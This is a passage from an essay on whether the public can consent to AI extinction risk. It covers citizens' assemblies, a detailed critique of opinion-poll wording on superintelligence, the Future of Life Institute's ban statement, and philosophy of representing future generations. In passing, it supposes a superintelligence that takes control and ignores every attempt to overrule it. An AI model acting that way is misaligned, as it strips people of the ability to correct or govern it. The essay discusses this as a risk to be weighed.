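Deliberation also changes the members' minds, as intended, so their final vote indicates what the public might think after hearing the evidence. For everyone else, that is closer to hypothetical consent than to actual agreement. Ireland dealt with this by following its citizens' assembly with a popular vote. The assembly, made up of 99 members and a chair, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed.

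An extinction vote would also need a rule about what majority is enough, and a larger sample would not settle whether any majority may bind the people who refuse. Taiwan's method could at least make the result more informative by asking members whether they support a proposal, can live with it or cannot accept it. A plan that 60 percent supported and 38 percent could live with would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one that 60 percent supported and 40 percent could not accept.

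### Informing people when experts disagree

An assembly could do most of its work without deciding which forecaster is right. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society will accept to pursue its goals. Members could set the limit on risk, as Martin Rees wanted the public to do for physics experiments, and scientists could estimate whether a system was within it.

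This division of labour fails if the scientists' estimates fall on both sides of the limit. Suppose the assembly sets the limit at 1 percent, nine of ten scientists put the risk at 0.1 percent, and the tenth puts it at 20 percent. The developer may build if the median estimate of 0.1 percent is used, but not if the average of about 2.1 percent is used. Choosing between the median and the average is partly a decision about how cautious to be, so the assembly should make it in advance.

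Members would still need good evidence. The UN's scientific panel could testify. In Finlay (2026), *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes how much is missing by comparing today's policymaking to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a shared definition of a car. The best procedure is probably the one Cambridge used, in which scientists who disagreed answered residents' questions. Ordinary people can't check an alignment proof, but they can notice when an expert dodges a question or owns shares in the company developing the AI.

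### Too slow, and too easy to manipulate

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, says that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies have met worldwide, but admits that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate needed seven weekends over about nine months for 150 people who shared a language. AI developers may release several generations of models before a global assembly has finished recruiting its members.

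Landemore replies that the chatbot draft could be ready within months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* adds that speed matters little for setting a tolerable level of risk, because that task doesn't usually involve diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would stop a developer from going ahead before the answer arrived, a problem Cambridge solved with its moratorium.

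Landemore worries most about manipulation in the chatbot tier, since the models would both ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries, which found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests using several models that argue with one another and record their disagreements. This would help less than it seems to because, as she acknowledges, a few labs would still control all the models. She would also have people review the draft in the later tiers, which is a better safeguard.

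Those tiers have their own weakness, which is that 1,000 people are much easier to bribe or threaten than billions. Secret ballots would help, as would keeping members' names private until the assembly had finished.

### Companies as conveners

If OpenAI asks the world what it thinks of OpenAI's work, people have reason to doubt the result. Landemore replies that no government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people, and that the UN should run the concluding assembly so that the companies don't control the process. She accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected them.

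That comparison works for rules about privacy or bias, but not for permission to risk extinction, because no one would be left to correct a mistake. A chatbot consultation could therefore be a fair basis for a list of things AI must not do, or for a call to slow down, long before it could justify taking that risk.

Austin describes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but it has no overseer, whereas a federal commission oversees that regulator. Adding a public consultation would not give the public any control.

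Other critics distrust the lottery. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, accuses her of trying to save democracy by taking the democracy out of it, since she would abolish elections for politicians. She replies in the book's summary that people would still vote on issues. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary panels and more to lasting democratic publics. Unions, parties and churches can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly disbands. Their staying power isn't a reason to avoid an assembly on AI, and these groups might be the ones who make a government listen to it.

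### Nobody has to obey

The French president promised to pass on his climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A global assembly would be easier to ignore, because no world government exists to make such a promise. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online consultations can attract many people, but that without an institution's commitment those people may have no real influence.

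Landemore doesn't claim that her constitution would be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily but campaigners still invoke, and which has gained influence over decades. She adds that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. These pressures might work well on a developer that cares about its reputation. They protect less well against extinction, because a single developer that ignored the constitution could be enough to cause it, and the world may not have decades to wait for the constitution to gain influence.

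Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for the public to have a formal place in the UN's Global Dialogue, with community assemblies and global deliberation feeding into the talks. Since the Dialogue can't give orders, an assembly attached to it couldn't either.

A global assembly would have much more power if a ban were already in force. Governments could add a clause to the draft treaty of November 2025 requiring the approval of a global assembly, a referendum or both before the treaty's council could lift the ban on superintelligence. Developers would then have to wait for that approval, so the people of the world would not have to stop them.

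## Do opinion polls show consent or refusal?

Nobody has held a world vote on advanced AI, but pollsters have been asking people about it for years. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said. He added that his institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable, but its poll covered only 2,000 Americans.

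Aguirre claimed that the public had refused. Defenders of the developers sometimes claim that the public has accepted AI, or at least hasn't objected. Polls are evidence about both claims, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the pollsters asked, whom they asked, and how much thought people gave to their answers.

### What the pollsters asked

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, ran for the institute in the autumn of 2025. The firm asked American voters about superintelligence again a year later, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll that Politico commissioned from the London company Public First. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*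 (2026) gives the latest results from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll by the magazine The Argument. Outside the United States, Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) describes a survey of Australians, and Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries.

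| Poll | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, by Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | How should "superhuman AI" be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| University of Queensland (Noetel) | 933 Australians | 2025 | Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and live 20 years longer? | About half would not |
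| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US | Dec 2025 | Which of two invented sets of AI rules do you prefer? | Safety beats innovation by 12 points |
| The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 registered US voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? What are your top two issues? | 27% call it likely; 6% name AI |
| Politico, by Public First | 2,064 US adults | 13–15 Sept 2026 | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? Pause or continue? | 63% moderate or higher; 48% pause, 31% continue |
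| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered US voters | Late Sept 2026 | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed; 61% expect humans to keep little or no control |
| AP-NORC | US adults | Published 8 Oct 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast; 8% too slowly; 27% about right |

Most Americans in these polls are worried about AI, and very few want it to be developed faster. But the figures vary a good deal, in large part because pollsters asked different questions.

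### How the question changes the answer

Politico reported that 63 percent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day, while The Argument found that only 27 percent thought extinction likely. Both findings can be right because Politico's figure combines the 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain, the 20 percent who saw a significant risk and the 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent might reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely.

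Some of the 17 percent probably didn't answer seriously. When the Pew Research Center asked online volunteers in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 percent of those under 30 said yes.

Results also change when a poll asks for a number instead of a word. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) offered Americans a scale, and about two thirds chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. When it later asked for a percentage by the year 2100, the average answer was 26 percent. The second question covered a longer period, and a minority with very high answers raised the average. In a yes-or-no poll by Roy Morgan, 20 percent of Australians saw a risk of extinction within 20 years, according to B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves*. Another Australian survey, with a graded scale and a 50-year horizon, found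 that about a third thought extinction at least moderately likely.

Even fewer people name AI as an extinction risk when the question doesn't mention it. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent who named climate change and 42 percent who named nuclear and similar weapons.

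The way a question is asked can also affect the answers of better-informed people. The organisers of the Harvard event, where the audience's average answer was 50.5 percent, took their question from the survey of AI researchers. But they added the word "unimpeded" and asked people to tick a range, whereas the researchers had written in a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists both changes among the possible reasons why the audience's answers were so much higher than the researchers'.

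Questions about policy have the same problem. Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64 percent in favour of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but its respondents rated each policy separately and could support several. Since 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, at least 37 percent (73 + 64 − 100) supported both that and a pause. In the same month as Politico's poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose "pause" over "continue" would probably choose "slow down" if pollsters offered it.

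Some answers to the institute's survey are hard to interpret. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was their most popular policy, so some of them must have supported both. When asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, 23 percent of respondents called it a bad reason. They may have thought the danger was unrealistic, or the double negative may have confused them.

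Many people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding sentence about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both views, but a campaigner could quote either figure alone.

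### Who pays for the polls

Several poll sponsors want a particular answer. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users, and 63 percent said yes. The question suggested several dangerous uses, and a respondent who thought even one was possible would be right to answer yes.

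*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports 86 percent support for a guaranteed off switch. According to TIME, the institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. The institute's questionnaire (2026) also explains some policies in detail and gives their supporters' case before asking for an opinion, so the answers partly measure the effect of that explanation. The research project AI Impacts warns that Public First, which ran Politico's poll, may also have an agenda.

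Pollsters with no obvious stake in AI policy also find unease about AI, so although sponsors can inflate a poll's numbers, they didn't create the unease. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). NBC News found that 57 percent of voters thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 16 percent expected AI's effects to be positive.

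Few of these questions are about extinction, however. A parent worried about homework and a truck driver worried about his job may both say that AI is moving too fast without expressing any view on superintelligence. The two Bryson Gillette surveys are better evidence of views on superintelligence because they defined the term for respondents.

### How much risk people say they would take

The Australian survey comes closest to asking whether people consent to the risk. Noetel and his colleagues at the University of Queensland asked people whether they would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and about half refused.

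Häggström doubted that most people would accept a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Noetel's respondents split roughly evenly when the benefit was far smaller, so Häggström may have underestimated how many people would accept, at least in Australia. The comparison is rough, though, because a catastrophe could leave survivors, including the respondent.

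The same 933 people also gave an answer that seems to contradict this one. When the researchers asked what safety standard AI should meet, 94 percent said that it should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at one in 30 million per flight, so a 1 percent risk is 300,000 times as large. If half the sample would take the 1 percent gamble, then at least 44 percent (94 + 50 − 100) both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and accepted the 1 percent risk.

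People can reasonably hold both views, because one question asked what they were entitled to expect from a product and the other asked what they would give up for something wonderful. But a government could use this survey to justify almost any risk threshold between one in 30 million and 1 percent, depending on which answer it used.

In a third version of the question, 80 percent of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI for ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would wait 50 years. Under Bostrom's formula, by contrast, superintelligence should be launched at once if the risk is 5 percent.

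As Noetel summarises it, this question leaves out what people would lose by waiting. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million lives on average. About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during the ten-year delay, so waiting would save lives overall only if AI could have prevented less than about 58 percent of those deaths. Support for waiting might well fall if the pollster explained this, though it might also rise if she mentioned future generations.

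### Opinions that people hold lightly

In The Argument's poll, 25 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent both thought this likely and ranked AI that highly.

One explanation is that many people don't believe what they told the pollster, or believe it only as they believe that the sun will eventually burn out. Another is that they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that with AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who thinks this has little reason to base their vote on AI. Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a trial with 3,467 adults in 2026 and found that, of the AI harms it tested, people were least willing to act after reading about extinction and most willing after reading about environmental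 damage.

Jain and his colleagues think public opinion is still forming and could shift quickly after a crisis. They compare it to opinion on abortion in the United States, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. But some people already feel strongly. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies found so much anger in respondents' own comments that it doubted multiple-choice questions could capture that anger.

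News coverage also affects how people answer polls. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias and misinformation. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

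The first half of that result matters more for the question of consent. If a few headlines can raise concern, any poll partly reflects the month's news. Public First began its interviews for Politico on 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The timing doesn't make the answers false, since people learn about most dangers from the news, but the same question in a quiet month would probably have produced a lower number.

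Behaviour doesn't match the polls either. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favourably. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to accepting a risk of extinction, but it suggests that people who tell pollsters they dislike "AI" may not be thinking of the tools they use.

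### Outside the United States

Most polls about superintelligence are American. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey is the best attempt to correct this. Each person saw pairs of invented regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would run them, and whether they were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices without asking directly, which makes it harder for respondents to give the answer they think sounds good.

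Safety mattered most to people, who chose the safety-minded rules about 56 percent of the time and the innovation-minded ones about 44 percent. This preference was clear but mild, and far from a refusal. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. The result in China was in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

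The countries differed more over who should be in charge. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Five of the seven countries wanted international rules. The exceptions were the two countries that lead AI development. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

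Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so their results are weak evidence of how people view a risk of extinction. They recruited respondents through a commercial survey company, and such companies have trouble reaching people who are rarely or never online. In China, people may also be wary of telling a stranger that they disagree with government policy.

A survey of 24,493 people in 11 richer countries, described in Social Europe (2026), found majorities in every country for an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Here too, answers depended on the scenario, with people wanting much looser rules on AI that replaces workers when told that it would also create new jobs. Worry varies even more between countries than support for regulation does. Pew found in 2025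 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were.

So when Aguirre says that humanity has answered, he is speaking for people nobody has polled. A farmer in Malawi might be more frightened of AI than an American is, or might think a small risk worth taking for a decent hospital.

### What a "no" to a pollster is worth

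A patient's consent to an operation counts only if she understood what she was agreeing to, but a competent adult's refusal counts even if she misunderstood the operation. The surgeon may explain it and ask again, but he may not operate in the meantime. By this standard, the faults of opinion polls weaken evidence of consent much more than evidence of refusal. If 60 percent of people told a pollster that they would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction, their ignorance would be a good reason to disregard the result. When 58 percent of voters say that companies should not build superintelligence, their ignorance is a reason to give them better information, perhaps through deliberation in a citizens' assembly, but not a reason to build it anyway.

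If a poll majority could refuse any project, physicists would never have switched on the Large Hadron Collider. In the poll that John Ellis described to CERN's staff, most people said it wasn't worth the risk. The best reply is that polls are good evidence of which risks people will tolerate but bad evidence of how large a risk is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* says of Politico's 63 percent that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will actually kill us. CERN could answer its critics with independent evidence that the danger was far below anything they would worry about. AI developers can't do that yet, so they can't dismiss the public's refusal as a mistake about the facts.

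Another problem is that nobody told Politico's respondents that their answers might stop anything, and some would surely have thought harder if they had been deciding. So a poll shows only that people would probably refuse if someone with the power to act asked them. That is weaker than a refusal, but it means that anyone who would impose the risk ought to ask them first.

Polls are most useful for rebutting people who claim that they already have permission. AP-NORC found that 65 percent of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, and 67 percent disapprove of how Trump has handled it. These findings make it harder to believe that Congress's silence authorises the developers. At the least, most Americans do not share the wish expressed in Trump's promise to "encourage" superintelligence.

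Polls still cannot overrule a legislature. Britain abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it, and hardly anyone thinks Parliament lacked the right. An act of Congress accepting a stated risk would likewise count as acceptance on behalf of Americans, however unpopular it was. Polls matter more while Congress has made no decision for them to conflict with.

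A poll also cannot authorise anything. A candidate who leads the polls by 20 points a week before an election has not yet been elected. Voters know in advance when an election will happen, what they are deciding and what the result will do, and each of them can take part. A pollster chooses the question and the day and calls 2,000 people, and the rest of the country learns about the poll afterwards.

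### "Strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, would give public opinion a formal role. It asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". More than 2,000 people had signed it when The Daily Beast published *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Frank Wilczek, the physicist who in 1999 had thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", also signed it.

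Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is hardly a ban and simply asks for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but not the second, which would let the public keep superintelligence illegal even if scientists agreed it was safe, perhaps because people feared for their jobs or disliked the idea. Letting them do so conflicts with Masley's view that a majority should not control what other people build.

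The second condition makes more sense if "safely" allows some risk. Scientists might agree that a project had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone and call that safe by the standards of the field. The public would then decide whether 0.1 percent was acceptable, which is close to the rule Martin Rees proposed for physics experiments. This is the best argument for having two conditions instead of one, though it isn't explicit in the statement.

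The Future of Life Institute's poll shows how much the result depends on how answers are counted. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. That would include the roughly 11 percent who were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes and the 16 percent who gave ambiguous answers.

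A lobbyist who wanted the ban lifted could do the same in reverse. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of Americans said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Once scientists confirmed this, the 34 percent would have what they had asked for. The lobbyist could then announce that 70 percent of Americans did not object in principle and call that strong public buy-in, even if nobody had changed their mind since 2025.

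To prevent this, the ban would have to define buy-in before anyone wanted to lift it. It could require that the survey question state the estimated risk and the alternatives, including a longer wait, and that an organisation with no stake in the answer run the survey. It could count only people who said yes. Two thirds would be a natural reading of "strong". Support would also have to last. The Quinnipiac figure moved by 11 points in a year, and developers whose chatbots more than a billion people use every week would have the motive and the means to move it further. Requiring the same result in, say, three yearly surveys would make a brief campaign much less effective.

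"Public" is the hardest word to define. The signatories come from many countries, but the institute published the statement alongside a poll of Americans only. If buy-in in the United States were enough, 4 percent of humanity would decide for the rest. The obvious reading is the public worldwide, and measuring its buy-in would take surveys in every region and extra effort to reach the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

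Even then, the statement says only that the ban should not end before both conditions are met. It doesn't say that the ban must end afterwards, or who would end it. Surveys could therefore be used to prevent a government from calling a vote on superintelligence while most people opposed it, but permission would have to come from the vote itself. If the vote matched the most favourable reading of the institute's poll, 70 percent to 30, about 80 million American adults would have said "never" and been overruled.

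## Who can speak for people not yet born?

Those 80 million Americans would at least have had a vote. People not yet born can't vote or choose someone to vote for them. That is true of any decision with lasting effects, but a risk of extinction adds a difficulty. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly in 2030, someone who falls ill from it in 2130 can rightly blame that government. If everyone dies in 2030, nobody will exist in 2130 to blame anyone, and it isn't obvious that the people who would have lived then have lost anything.

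### The non-identity problem

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Anything that affects when people meet or have children therefore affects who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would exist even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's best-known example, in which a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries, and after that life is much worse. By then the policy will have changed who met and when they had children so much that probably nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. So if an act can be wrong only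 when it is bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong. Most people think the community did act wrongly, but philosophers still disagree about how to explain why.

The same puzzle would arise after an AI disaster that some people survived. Suppose a system takes control in 2030, and in 2200 the survivors' descendants live poor, closely supervised lives that they still find worth living. They would never have been born without the disaster, so none of them can say they would have been better off if it hadn't happened.

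One reply is that we have duties to future people whoever they turn out to be. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy describes a version that gives rights to future human beings as a class rather than to particular individuals. A landlord has a similar duty to keep a flat safe for the next tenant, even if he doesn't know who that will be.

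A landlord who lets a flat rot wrongs whoever moves in next, but this comparison doesn't cover extinction, which would leave no future people to wrong. Most people would say that, at least in ordinary life, you can't wrong a person by preventing her from ever being born. A couple who decide against a second child haven't mistreated the child they might have had. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

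### Rights, claims and losses

In *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001), Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek argued that people who don't exist can't have anything, and so can't have rights. They thought justice depends on rights, so they concluded that we have no duties of justice to future generations, though we should still care about their welfare. On this view, accepting an extinction risk doesn't violate the rights of unborn people, and nobody can demand a say on their behalf.

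González-Ricoy replies that future people will have rights once they are born, and that this gives us duties now. He seems right. If a man hides a bomb under a school and sets it to explode in 100 years, he violates the rights of the children it kills, although none of them exists when he sets it.

But these claims depend on the children being born. Oddly, this means a developer whose system killed everybody would wrong only the people alive at the time, while one whose system ruined the world for the survivors would also wrong everyone born afterwards. Extinction would still be an enormous crime against the eight billion people alive, but the claims of future people count more directly against outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of control.

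A third position is that extinction would be bad whether or not it wronged anyone who might have been born. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Everyone but a few extremists agrees the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death. On what Torres calls further-loss views, the state would be bad too. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing all of it was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent, because only total extinction destroys the whole future.

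Some further-loss theorists count the happy lives that nobody would live, and others point to the end of art, science and morality. Counting happy lives can lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If more happy lives always make the world better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

Torres mostly rejects further-loss views and holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely decided not to have children, Torres would see nothing bad in humanity's disappearance. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought such a decision would be the greatest of crimes.

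The positions differ most clearly in a case where every living person has agreed to a 5 percent risk of extinction. On Torres's view, there would be little left to object to if everyone had understood the risk and agreed freely. On a further-loss view, the living would have agreed only for themselves. Similarly, a family can vote unanimously to sell its own furniture, but not the paintings it holds in trust for its descendants. The living also could not accept the risk for themselves alone, because a disaster that killed all of them would prevent any later generation from existing.

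In practice, no developer can get the agreement of every living person, so imposing that risk would already wrong people alive now. The dispute about the unborn would matter more after a worldwide vote in favour of building. Someone with a further-loss view could accept that the vote bound the minority and still say that the majority had no right to risk humanity's future.

### Trustees for the unborn

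Ordinary law already lets somebody speak for people not yet born. When a grandfather leaves money in trust for all his grandchildren, some of them may not have been born when the family wants to change the terms. Under a 1958 English law, a court can agree to the change on behalf of the unborn grandchildren, but in most cases only if it would benefit them.

A judge can safely assume that the grandchildren will want money, but a government knows much less about what people will want in 2200. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson therefore proposes a narrower kind of trusteeship. He thinks democracies favour the present because politicians serve short terms and answer to the people who feel a law's effects now. He would make living citizens and their representatives trustees of the democratic process, with a duty to leave later citizens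 at least as much power to make collective decisions as they have themselves. He adapts this from John Locke, who thought a person could take land for himself if he left "enough, and as good" for others.

The duty of Thompson's trustee avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't refer to particular individuals. It also fits the fear of losing control of AI. Suppose a superintelligence ran the world kindly, kept everyone healthy and ignored every attempt to overrule it. Someone who only added up years of healthy life would approve, but the trustee would object because people born later couldn't change how the world was run.

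Thompson's argument fits extinction less well, because it assumes that there will be future citizens who need a working democracy, and after extinction there would be no one to lack one. A defender could answer with the example of the grandfather's trust. A trustee who bets the grandchildren's fund can't excuse himself by pointing out that losing the bet would also have killed their parents before they had children. When he made the bet, he was responsible for keeping the fund for any grandchildren who might be born.

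Thompson would not give the trustees seats in parliament, since nobody could say how many seats future people should have or who should elect their representatives. His model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside the government and could veto laws that harmed the common people. The modern trustees might be an expert commission or a citizens' assembly. They could suspend a government decision that threatened future democracy, subject to review by judges, and require governments to publish how a policy might weaken later citizens' power to decide. He offers these powers as speculation.

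### A representative nobody can dismiss

A member of parliament represents her voters partly because they chose her and can remove her, which people not yet born cannot do. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that representatives of future people could use the role to pursue their own agenda, since the people they claim to speak for can't contradict them. The same danger arises when an executive says he is building superintelligence for the sake of trillions of future people, because he has appointed himself their spokesman.

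Thompson accepts that future people can't hold their trustees to account, but argues that a well-designed role can shape how a trustee behaves, and that trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much. González-Ricoy describes other theories on which a person can represent people who never chose her. For example, a court or an international body might recognise her as their representative, or she might share their interests, as today's young people may share those of the next generation.

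Recognition by a court seems the most useful of these, because a judge can monitor what the trustee does. To do that, however, the judge needs claims that can be checked. Experts can test a trustee's claim that a decision can't be reversed, but nobody can disprove her claim that people in 2200 will want to live on Mars. So the less a trustee claims to know about future people's wishes, the easier it is to hold her to account.

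### Institutions for the long term

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill propose more ambitious institutions based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority because most of the people our actions could affect are not yet born. They would begin with government research institutes, permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lottery, and posterity impact statements on any law with effects beyond the next few years. The assemblies could only advise, but John and MacAskill think governments would damage their reputations by ignoring them.

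Impact statements on new laws would miss most of the risk from AI, because developers don't need a new law to build more powerful systems. To cover that risk, a government would have to require companies to file a statement before training a model above a certain size.

In the longer run, John and MacAskill imagine an upper house of parliament that works only for future generations and must approve every law. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lottery. To hold them accountable, their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by the house sitting at that time.

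The pension is clever, but it would work badly for extinction risks because members would never lose money for accepting one. Suppose the house approved a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If humanity survived, a later house would reward the members for their foresight. If everyone died, there would be no later house to cut their pensions.

### What governments have tried

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its remit included science and technology, and its commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, could see every bill and have his opinion attached to it. He could also demand documents from ministries and other public bodies, according to the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, but not from ordinary private companies.

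The commissioner's strongest power was almost accidental. He could delay a bill because committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. He rarely did so, and then mostly behind the scenes, because it annoyed everybody. Even so, the commission lasted only one term, until 2006. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) attributes its end to its cost and to members' feeling that it interfered too much in their work. One member complained that an outsider was telling them what was morally good and bad, when deciding that was their job.

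Hungary's parliament set up a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008. The first, Sándor Fülöp, could call on polluters to stop and could take them to court. In 2012 a new constitution merged his office with those of the ombudsmen for civil rights and minority rights. He became a deputy with a staff of four and resigned that year, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, on the merged office's website. The current deputy can still comment on draft laws. The research project Converge judged in a poster that the office had had limited influence on legislation.

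John and MacAskill take the two cases as a sign that powerful bodies of this kind are too partisan to survive a change of government. The cases are limited evidence for that. Israel's commissioner had no veto, and Hungary's reform also ended the separate office for minority rights, so its government wasn't singling out future generations. The Israeli case does show that a legislature elected by the living can abolish the office of a trustee who irritates it.

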